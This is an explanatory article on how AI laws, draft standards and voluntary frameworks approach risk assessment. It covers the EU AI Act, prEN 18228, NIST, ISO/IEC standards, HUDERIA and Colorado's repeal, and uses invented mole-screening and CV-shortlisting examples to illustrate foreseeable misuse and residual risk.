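# Risk assessment in AI regulation: foreseeable misuse, bias, human oversight and residual risk

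## What is an AI risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about how an AI system could harm people and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to accept. Assessors list the possible harms, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, add safeguards, and then judge the remaining risk. They record each step so that a manager, customer or regulator can check it later. The company that develops the system does most of this work, starting before anyone uses the system and continuing for as long as it is in use.

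Several AI laws require risk assessment, and voluntary frameworks recommend it in much the same form. The method is older than these laws and frameworks. Engineers developed most of it for machines and medical devices, and specialists in data protection and human rights added a way to consider the people affected.

### From hazard to harm

AI risk assessment takes most of its vocabulary from product safety. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are adapting that vocabulary to AI in a draft standard, prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* previews the draft, which defines a harm as an injury to a person's health or an interference with a person's fundamental rights, such as privacy or equal treatment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

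Suppose a company trains software to tell harmless moles from skin cancers, using photographs that nearly all show pale skin. The shortage of photographs of darker skin is the hazard. It injures nobody until the software is used. When a clinic uses the software on a patient with dark skin, that patient is exposed to the hazard. Engineers call this exposure a hazardous situation. Harm follows if the software labels a cancer harmless, the doctor believes the label, and treatment starts months late. The doctor may instead distrust the result and order a biopsy, which can prevent the delay.

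The company that develops the software and supplies it under its own name is the provider. The clinic, which uses the software in its own work, is the deployer, and the patient is neither. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a broad claim in a brochure can widen the purpose that the provider has to assess. The assessment also has to cover misuse, meaning use that the provider did not intend, where the provider can reasonably foresee it.

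A risk control measure is a change to a system's design, data, instructions or supervision that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For instance, the mole company could add photographs of dark skin or tell clinics to confirm every result with a specialist. The risk that remains after such measures is called the residual risk.

### Two origins

Product developers began using structured methods of risk analysis only after the Second World War, according to *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind that standard. The growth of aviation and worries about nuclear power stations drove the change. One of the new methods was fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

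*Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), usually known as Guide 51, gave writers of safety standards a common vocabulary. Published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, it defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm and stated that "there can be no absolute safety". It also separated evaluating a risk from judging whether that risk is acceptable. Evaluating a risk means working out how probable and how large the harm is, which the guide called "an empirical scientific activity". Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the society concerned and on what better design could achieve. The same distinction applies to AI, where testing can measure how many cancers diagnostic software misses but can't determine how many are too many.

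The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), kept this outlook. It warned against the word "safe" because the public tends to take it to mean that no danger exists, and it preferred "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". It assumed that every product carries some residual risk, and it described a loop in which a designer identifies users, uses and hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, and reduces it until it is tolerable.

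Makers of medical devices gradually turned that loop into a full management process. An early European standard, EN 1441, covered only risk analysis. According to van Vroonhoven, the international committees converted it with minimal editing into ISO 14971-1 in 1998, then in 2000 published the first edition of ISO 14971, which covered the process from planning through monitoring after sale. The current edition is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019).

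The AI draft is closely based on ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. The draft contains the same sentence with "providers" in place of "manufacturers", and its chapters follow nearly the same order. The draft's introduction, printed in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), names product-safety risk management as the foundation.

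Impact assessment came to AI from data protection and human rights work. It starts with the people a planned activity would affect and examines what the activity would do to them. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should find out how their activities affect people's rights and consult those people as part of the process.

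For AI, the closest descendant is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the EU AI Act requires of certain deployers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to it in December 2025. According to the summary in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the assessment is a milestone in deciding whether to deploy a system at all. The organisation considers how severe and how likely the negative impacts are, and involves affected people or their representatives, along with experts in fundamental rights. It then puts safeguards in place, monitors them, and makes the process public.

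Both traditions consider severity and likelihood, which makes them look more alike than they are in practice. A device manufacturer assesses a product for all its users at once, and ISO expressly excludes the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. An impact assessment covers one organisation's use of a system, in one place, on identifiable groups of people. The manufacturer's assessment can miss what happens locally, and a deployer who does only an impact assessment may know little about how the system was built.

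The draft's definition of harm combines the two traditions. Its drafters took the definition from Guide 51, added interference with fundamental rights, and removed damage to property and the environment except where that damage can in turn hurt people or their rights. According to the notes printed by iTeh Standards, an interference can occur without loss or suffering. If someone reads your personal information without your consent, they have already interfered with your right to privacy, whatever happens next and even if you don't know about it, as with covert surveillance. An assessor who waits for injuries or complaints will therefore overlook part of what the draft counts as harm.

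Product-safety methods do not entirely suit the assessment of risks to fundamental rights. They accept some level of risk, but the draft recognises absolute rights, which nobody may limit in any circumstances. CEN-CENELEC has devoted part of an annex to criteria for deciding when an interference with rights is acceptable. The committee is also preparing a separate report on fundamental rights impact assessment, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

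### The draft European standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of the AI Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted prEN 18228 in response. The draft is for providers of any size. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the first idea for a system to its retirement. It does not cover risks to the provider itself, such as a lawsuit or a failed launch.

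The standard is still a draft as of early December 2026, and its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. JTC 21 finished the text in December 2025. A twelve-week ballot opened on 7 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026). Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN plans to publish the final standard on 30 March 2027.

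The wording could change before then. A sister draft on quality management, prEN 18286, drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, as ETUC reported in February 2026. JTC 21 revised it, and by October the Commission had listed the published standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión de* (2026). A provider who follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The risk management draft does not have that status yet.

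Only the contents list, introduction, scope and most of the definitions of prEN 18228 are free to read. DIN sells the full 71-page draft from €173.40. The public can see the order of the steps from the chapter headings, but not what a provider must do under a heading such as "Hierarchy of risk control". Openness has become an issue for AI standards generally. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how these standards are developed.

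### The steps in order

The steps below follow the draft's headings. Their explanations come from Guide 51 and the medical device standard, where the same steps have a longer history. The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a similar sequence (the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the provision).

The provider begins by setting acceptability criteria, the rules it will later use to judge the residual risk. For the mole software, one criterion might be a maximum share of cancers that the software may miss in each group of patients. In the medical device process, top management sets the policy behind the criteria, and the criteria go into a written plan. Van Vroonhoven writes that setting them early helps to keep the later evaluation objective. A team that has spent two years on a product will be tempted to set the limit just above whatever risk it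 finds.

The next step is identification, in which the provider describes the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, notes the system characteristics that affect risk, and lists the hazards and the situations in which people would be exposed to them. ISO/IEC advises starting with the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and other people the product affects. The device standard also includes faults in the search, so the team would ask what the mole software does with a blurred photograph as well as a sharp one.

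To estimate a risk, the assessor judges the severity of the harm and its probability. Van Vroonhoven describes an optional way of splitting the probability in two:

P = P1 × P2

Here P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. In an invented example for the mole software, if 5 scans in 100 are of patients with dark skin, and 2 in 100 of those end in a harmful delay, then P is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one harm in every 1,000 scans. One hazard can produce several situations, and one situation several harms, and each of these needs its own estimate. Assessing only the worst case is a mistake, because a milder harm that happens often can be a greater risk. According to a note printed by iTeh Standards, severity need not be a number, which leaves room for harms, such as a loss of privacy, that nobody knows how to measure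 on a scale.

During evaluation, the provider compares each risk estimate with the criteria. If the risk meets them, the provider records the result; otherwise, the provider must control the risk. The draft also has a chapter on testing, between evaluation and control, that has no equivalent chapter in ISO 14971.

Guide 51 ranks risk controls in order of priority, with design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. This is because a feature built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. The mole company should therefore retrain the software on better photographs before printing a warning. It also has to check that each measure is in place, works, and creates no new risk. For example, software that refused to read dark skin would make no mistakes about it, but would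 exclude some patients from the service.

The provider then evaluates the residual risks, first individually and then for the system as a whole, because many small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. If the total is too high, van Vroonhoven says a device maker can add controls, modify the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. A device maker may also weigh the residual risk against the medical benefit. ISO 14971 has a heading for that comparison but the AI draft does not, so it is unclear how the draft's requirements treat benefits.

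Before release, the provider checks whether it has carried out its plan. After release, it monitors the system, which under the device standard means actively collecting information instead of waiting for complaints. The provider may have to return to an earlier step if it discovers a hazard nobody had thought of, if an estimate turns out to be too low, or if a safer technique has since become normal practice.

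### An invented example

The calculations use an invented case with invented figures. A company, the provider, develops and sells a tool that shortlists CVs. An employer that receives 18,000 applications a year, the deployer, uses the tool. Auditors have examined it on a sample of 1,800 applications. The applicants, who neither bought the tool nor chose to use it, are the people it could harm.

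## Which laws and frameworks require a risk assessment?

Whether anyone has to assess the CV-screening tool depends on where the company and the employer do business. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the company, as the tool's provider, to run a risk management process, but most private employers won't have to do their own assessment under the Act. California requires the employer to assess the tool. Colorado passed a law with the same requirement but repealed it before it took effect.

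Organisations can also follow voluntary frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how AI affects people. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA.

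| Instrument | Who assesses | Which harms count | When | Who outside checks or sees it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Throughout the system's life, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | An independent body for some biometric systems and regulated products; otherwise authorities on request | Yes |
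| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Harm to the fundamental rights of affected groups | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | An authority receives the results; the public can read a summary from most public authorities | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Throughout the system's life | Nobody | No |
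| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies | At planned intervals and after significant changes | Auditors, if the organisation seeks a certificate | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation that chooses to | Effects on the organisation's objectives | Throughout the system's life | Nobody | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | Throughout the system's life | Nobody | No |
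| HUDERIA | Public or private bodies, as each country decides | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Before use, then repeatedly | Depends on the country | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Suppliers of high-impact AI; developers of very large models | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Since 22 January 2026 | The science ministry receives results for very large models | Yes for risk management; the rights assessment is a best-efforts duty |
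| California's privacy rules | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Harm to consumers' privacy, including discrimination and economic loss | Before new processing; by 31 December 2027 for older processing | The privacy agency receives basic information, and full reports on request | Yes |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Harm to rights and safety | Before use, with a deadline of 3 April 2026 for compliance | The White House budget office and the public learn of waivers | Yes, for agencies |
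| Colorado's 2024 law | Deployers | Algorithmic discrimination | Yearly and after major changes | The attorney general, on request | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nobody | None assessed; people receive notices instead | From 1 January 2027 | Not applicable | Yes, but with no assessment |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bases its duties on how AI is used. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. This software is legally high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists systems that filter job applications, and it would remain so even if the provider estimated that every harm was rare and mild.

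The Act allows exceptions for listed systems that do only minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, as CV tools generally do. A provider that relies on an exception must still register the system in an EU database and summarise its grounds, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes the product-safety procedure a legal duty for providers. The provider must continue the process throughout the system's life and ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It must test the system before release, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already manages risk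 under another EU law may combine the two processes.

The duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Suppose the employer gives its recruiters ten seconds to check each shortlist. The CV company can warn against this in its instructions and design the screen to show recruiters the reasons for a ranking, but it can't hire more recruiters. Article 9 does not cover the part of the risk that only the employer can reduce.

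For most systems in Annex III, nobody outside the company checks the assessment before the system goes on sale. The provider examines its own technical documentation, declares that the system complies, and keeps the declaration for ten years. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand the documentation later. Providers of biometric systems, however, must go to a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications.

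AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. If medical device law requires a notified body to examine software that checks moles, that body will also examine whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements, including risk management. The Commission can extend outside assessment to CV-screening tools and the rest of Annex III without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the extra work.

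### The deployer's assessment

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services, except where the system is a safety component of critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses the CV tool will therefore have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it on the same number of applicants will not. The chain may still need to carry out a separate data protection impact assessment.

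Before first use, the deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer, drawing on the provider's disclosures. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change.

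Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require anyone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 27 alone, a council could describe a serious risk to disabled applicants, describe its complaints procedure, notify the authority and go ahead, though equality law might still stop it.

The list of contents also leaves out consultation with the people affected, which the guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights treats as part of the process. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticised the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards", and called for active participation and better transparency. Governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. A legal article, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article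 27 sets a minimum which national authorities may exceed, while the duties on providers are uniform so that AI products can circulate freely across the EU. If so, a country could require its councils to consult applicants, but it couldn't add its own risk management rules for the company that sells the tool.

How much of an assessment the public can see depends on who deploys the system and for what purpose. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. Banks and insurers do not have to register, so the authority receives their results but the public may not. For systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section and does not have to include the summary, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. The people affected by these systems may therefore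 have little chance to read about the risks beforehand, even though errors could do them the most harm.

### The 2026 amendment and the draft template

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was that standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Countries had also had trouble setting up the bodies that would supervise the Act.

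The delay has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties for it begin, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. The postponement for Annex III gives providers sixteen more months to release systems under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so the council's version of the CV tool would eventually come under Article 9, while an unchanged version for private employers might not.

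The amendment also reduced paperwork for deployers, who may now refer to the relevant parts of an earlier data protection impact assessment in their rights assessment or copy them in. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, provided only that the rights assessment would "complement" a data protection impact assessment covering the same ground. A new Article 4a covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

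On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the rights assessment. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and an explanatory notice covers which deployers have to answer them, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems.

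Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and they will be able to fill it in online. Its wording therefore matters more than that of ordinary guidance. If the template doesn't ask about consulting applicants, a council officer who already has a long list of questions to answer is unlikely to add one. Separate duties and a code of practice cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

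### South Korea, California and the US government

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for hiring and loan decisions, must draw up and run a risk management plan, but they need only make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights. Public bodies are supposed to favour assessed products when they buy, which gives companies a commercial reason to do the assessment. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

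In California, the requirement comes from privacy law. Rules from the state's privacy agency, in effect since 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment from businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk to privacy. This includes using the data in technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. A business must assess new processing before it starts, and has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. From April 2028 it must send the agency basic information about its assessments. It must also provide a full report if the agency or the attorney general asks for one.

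The stated goal of the Californian assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits to the consumer, the business, other people or the public. An employer may therefore count the money it saves on recruiters as a benefit. Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention weighing risks against benefits. Two assessors could agree on every harm from the CV tool and still reach different conclusions, because only the one following the Californian rules would count the savings.

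In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-21, which directed US federal agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for their own use of "high-impact" AI. The memo's definition, quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for rights and safety.

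Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and complete an impact assessment that focuses on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, as ML Strategies (2025) reported. They had 365 days to document that they complied. An agency can waive a requirement, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

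The deadline was 3 April 2026, and agencies were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found a handful of departments still working on the requirements. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among those behind on publishing updated lists of their AI systems. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire to score its automated decision systems.

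### The voluntary frameworks

NIST published its framework in January 2023 and organised it around four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies across the organisation. "Map" means describing a system's context and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to treat and how. A May 2026 entry in the OECD's policy database, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes the framework as non-binding. It still matters in law because legislators can cite it as an example of reasonable practice.

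NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the web edition, the White House told the institute in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Organisations could still test for bias, and federal discrimination law would still apply. But removing the references could make bias easier to leave out, since a voluntary framework works mainly by drawing people's attention to particular issues.

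Of the three ISO/IEC standards, only 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an organisation can be certified against. It requires an AI risk assessment and an assessment of each system's impact on individuals and societies. The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so an auditor who certifies the CV company has found that it has a working procedure for assessing its tools, not that this particular tool treats applicants fairly.

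ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on the risk assessment and adapts ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment. It covers benefits as well as harms, and includes misuse. A company can use both standards without seeking a certificate, and many of the same people would probably work on both assessments.

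Of the voluntary methods, HUDERIA is the most explicit about involving people outside the organisation. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI and human rights. Countries that join the treaty must have some way of assessing AI's risks to those rights, but they don't have to use HUDERIA. Assessors first examine the setting in which the system would operate and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They then consult people the system may affect, assess each possible harm, and plan how to prevent or remedy it. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it would reach and how far it can be undone. This suits harms such as wrongful detention, which are grave for the person affected even when they are unlikely.

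### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important services. Developers had to give deployers documentation on testing, data and known risks. Deployers had to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and report discrimination to the attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that a deployer could show reasonable care through a programme consistent with NIST's framework.

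Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and soon formed a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies lobbied hard against the law. Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025, but a special session that August delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

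In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that parts of it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered an injunction. The legislature then passed SB 26-189 by an overwhelming majority, and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

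The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must instead tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. That person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's known risks and limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

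Supporters of the change thought the old law was too complicated and costly for companies, and preferred to give people direct rights. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the repeal, wrote that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It also objected that the new law exempts many likely users of the technology and does not let individuals sue under it. Goodwin's lawyers focused more on the exemptions that the legislature removed, such as the one for banks. Both descriptions have some basis, since the new law covers more financial firms but largely excludes most health care organisations and generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow existing insurance rules.

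Goodwin predicts that many companies will keep assessing risk anyway. When someone brings a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. A company that has tested its system will be better able to defend itself. The prediction is plausible for large companies with legal departments, but less so for a small employer that has never faced a discrimination claim and doesn't expect one.

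Notices and assessments also reveal different problems. Suppose the CV tool shortlists men much more often than women. A woman it rejects will receive an explanation of her own result, which may look reasonable, and she cannot compare it with 18,000 others. An assessment that counts results across all applicants could find the pattern before she applies. An assessment cannot correct a wrong date in her employment history, but the new law gives her a way to do that. Individual notices are still a poor substitute for an assessment when the problem is group bias. New York City's law on hiring tools addresses group bias by requiring a bias audit.

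### Shared steps and different meanings

Most of these laws and frameworks follow the same basic sequence, from identifying harms to reviewing the safeguards. An organisation can therefore reuse much of its evidence, such as test results and descriptions of data. Reusing the conclusions is harder, because similar terms can mean different things in each one.

The threshold for a duty, for example, differs between laws, so the same tool could be regulated in one place and unregulated in another. Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants and a recruiter reads the top fifty CVs before choosing ten. In the EU the tool is high-risk because of its intended purpose. Colorado's new law probably covers it too, because ranking can "materially influence" a decision. A US agency that used it would have to decide whether the ranking was a principal basis for the choice. In California, coverage would depend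 largely on whether the recruiter exercised judgement or simply accepted the ranking.

The meaning of "impact assessment" also varies. Under Article 27, it covers how one deployer's use of a system could harm fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42005, it also covers benefits, and a developer can carry it out for a product with many users. A document titled "impact assessment" may therefore not meet the Article 27 duty.

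The laws and frameworks differ most in what they mean by "risk". The AI Act uses the product-safety meaning, in which the harm is to people. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. Under that definition, a risk can also be beneficial, such as unexpectedly high sales. NIST's framework covers harm to both people and organisations.

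The CV tool's risk can be high under one meaning and low under the other. It might reject qualified people who took time off to care for relatives. If they never learn why, nobody sues, and the employer fills every post with someone competent, the risk to the employer's objectives is small, but the applicants lose jobs they might have had. Insurance against lawsuits would reduce the employer's risk further and do nothing for the applicants. A harmless but embarrassing error that reached the newspapers would pose a large risk to the employer and almost none to anyone else.

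Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should consider harm to people, which often costs the organisation money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. But harm is least likely to do so when people do not know that a system has harmed them or cannot afford to complain. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 will therefore need to revise its list of risks before using that list for Article 9. For example, it will need to replace "discrimination lawsuit" with the unfair rejection that might lead to one, and estimate how often such rejections happen, whether or not anyone sues.

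## How does an assessor decide which misuse is foreseeable?

The CV company's list of risks also needs to cover uses the company never intended. The company sells its tool only for hiring, but an employer might use it to rank existing staff and dismiss those at the bottom. The EU AI Act requires the company to assess such misuse only if it is reasonably foreseeable.

### The legal definition

Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect, either from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the AI system interacts with other software, whether or not that software is AI. The draft European standard previewed on iTeh Standards adopts this definition and adds two notes.

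The intended purpose covers the task and the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Misuse therefore includes using the system for its intended task outside that context or those conditions. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every shortlisted CV, a recruiter who invites the top ten applicants without reading their CVs is misusing the tool, even though it is meant for hiring. Narrow instructions don't shorten the assessment much, because a use that the provider excludes becomes a misuse that the provider can still expect people to try.

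According to the draft's notes, the behaviour of all types of relevant users counts, and misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Misuse therefore includes both a tired recruiter who misreads a score and a manager who knowingly ignores the instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 65* reproduces a passage from the Act's explanatory introduction that refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system.

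Interaction with other systems can produce a misuse that no single person chose. Suppose the employer's IT department connects the CV tool to email software that rejects every applicant who scores below 60. The IT department assumes that recruiters have checked the scores, and the recruiters assume that the software only sorts the applications, so applicants are rejected on their scores alone.

Most of the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety. Guide 51 and the medical device standard, ISO 14971, define it as use that the maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The AI Act adds interaction with other systems. A device maker might expect patients to reuse a disposable needle to save money, or nurses to silence an alarm that sounds too often. Foreseeable misuse is harder to assess for software, because a ranking function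 has many more other uses than a needle does.

Foreseeability also matters in product liability, where a court decides after an injury whether a product was defective. The court knows what went wrong, whereas the assessor has to predict it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software. Its recitals treat misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Product liability and risk assessment also cover different harms. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone, so the CV company could overlook a serious misuse and face no product liability claims.

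### Whether the provider must control misuse

Article 9 is less clear about what a provider must do once it has found a foreseeable misuse. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 9(2) has four steps. Under point (a), the provider identifies and analyses the risks of using the system as intended. Under point (b), it estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Point (c) covers other risks found through monitoring after sale. Point (d) requires measures to address the risks identified under point (a), but doesn't mention point (b).

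On a literal reading, the CV company would have to work out how much harm its tool could do in a round of redundancies, but would not have to do anything to prevent that harm.

The mismatch probably arose when negotiators merged three drafts. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, point (a) covered all known and foreseeable risks, and point (d) was not limited to the risks in any one point. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, wanted a narrower duty. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) reported that the Council's version excluded the risks of foreseeable misuse.

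The European Parliament's 2023 amendments (shown beside the original proposal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) instead moved misuse into point (a) and deleted point (b), but still tied the measures to "points a and b". The final law limits point (a) to intended use, keeps the Commission's point (b), and uses Parliament's wording for the measures without the reference to point (b). The omission looks like an editing error, although given the Council's position it could have been a deliberate compromise.

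On the narrow reading, a provider has to evaluate misuse but not control it. The wording of point (d) supports this, as does a change to the test for residual risk. The 2021 proposal required residual risk to be acceptable under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but the final Article 9(5) doesn't mention misuse. Evaluation would still have some purpose, because the Act separately requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, so the employer would at least be warned.

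On the broad reading, the provider must also control the risks of misuse. Article 9(5)(a) requires it to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", as far as technically feasible. That phrase refers to all of paragraph 2, in which only points (b) and (c) involve evaluation. Under Recital 65, providers should implement mitigation measures in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital can't create a duty that the articles lack, but it can help a court choose between two possible meanings.

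Medical device law also favours the broad reading. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) found that the Commission's wording on acceptable risk closely followed the EU's medical device regulation. That regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate or control the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The broad reading is stronger, mainly because of Article 9(5)(a). The choice of reading matters most for harms that only misuse can cause, such as unfair dismissals, and less when a misuse and the intended use share a hazard. For example, if the tool undervalues people with career breaks, correcting that fault will help applicants whether or not a recruiter reads their CVs. The duty doesn't apply to hiring tools yet, so courts haven't had a chance to settle the question. Providers who follow the draft standard will have to control misuse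 anyway, since its acceptability criteria cover both intended use and misuse.

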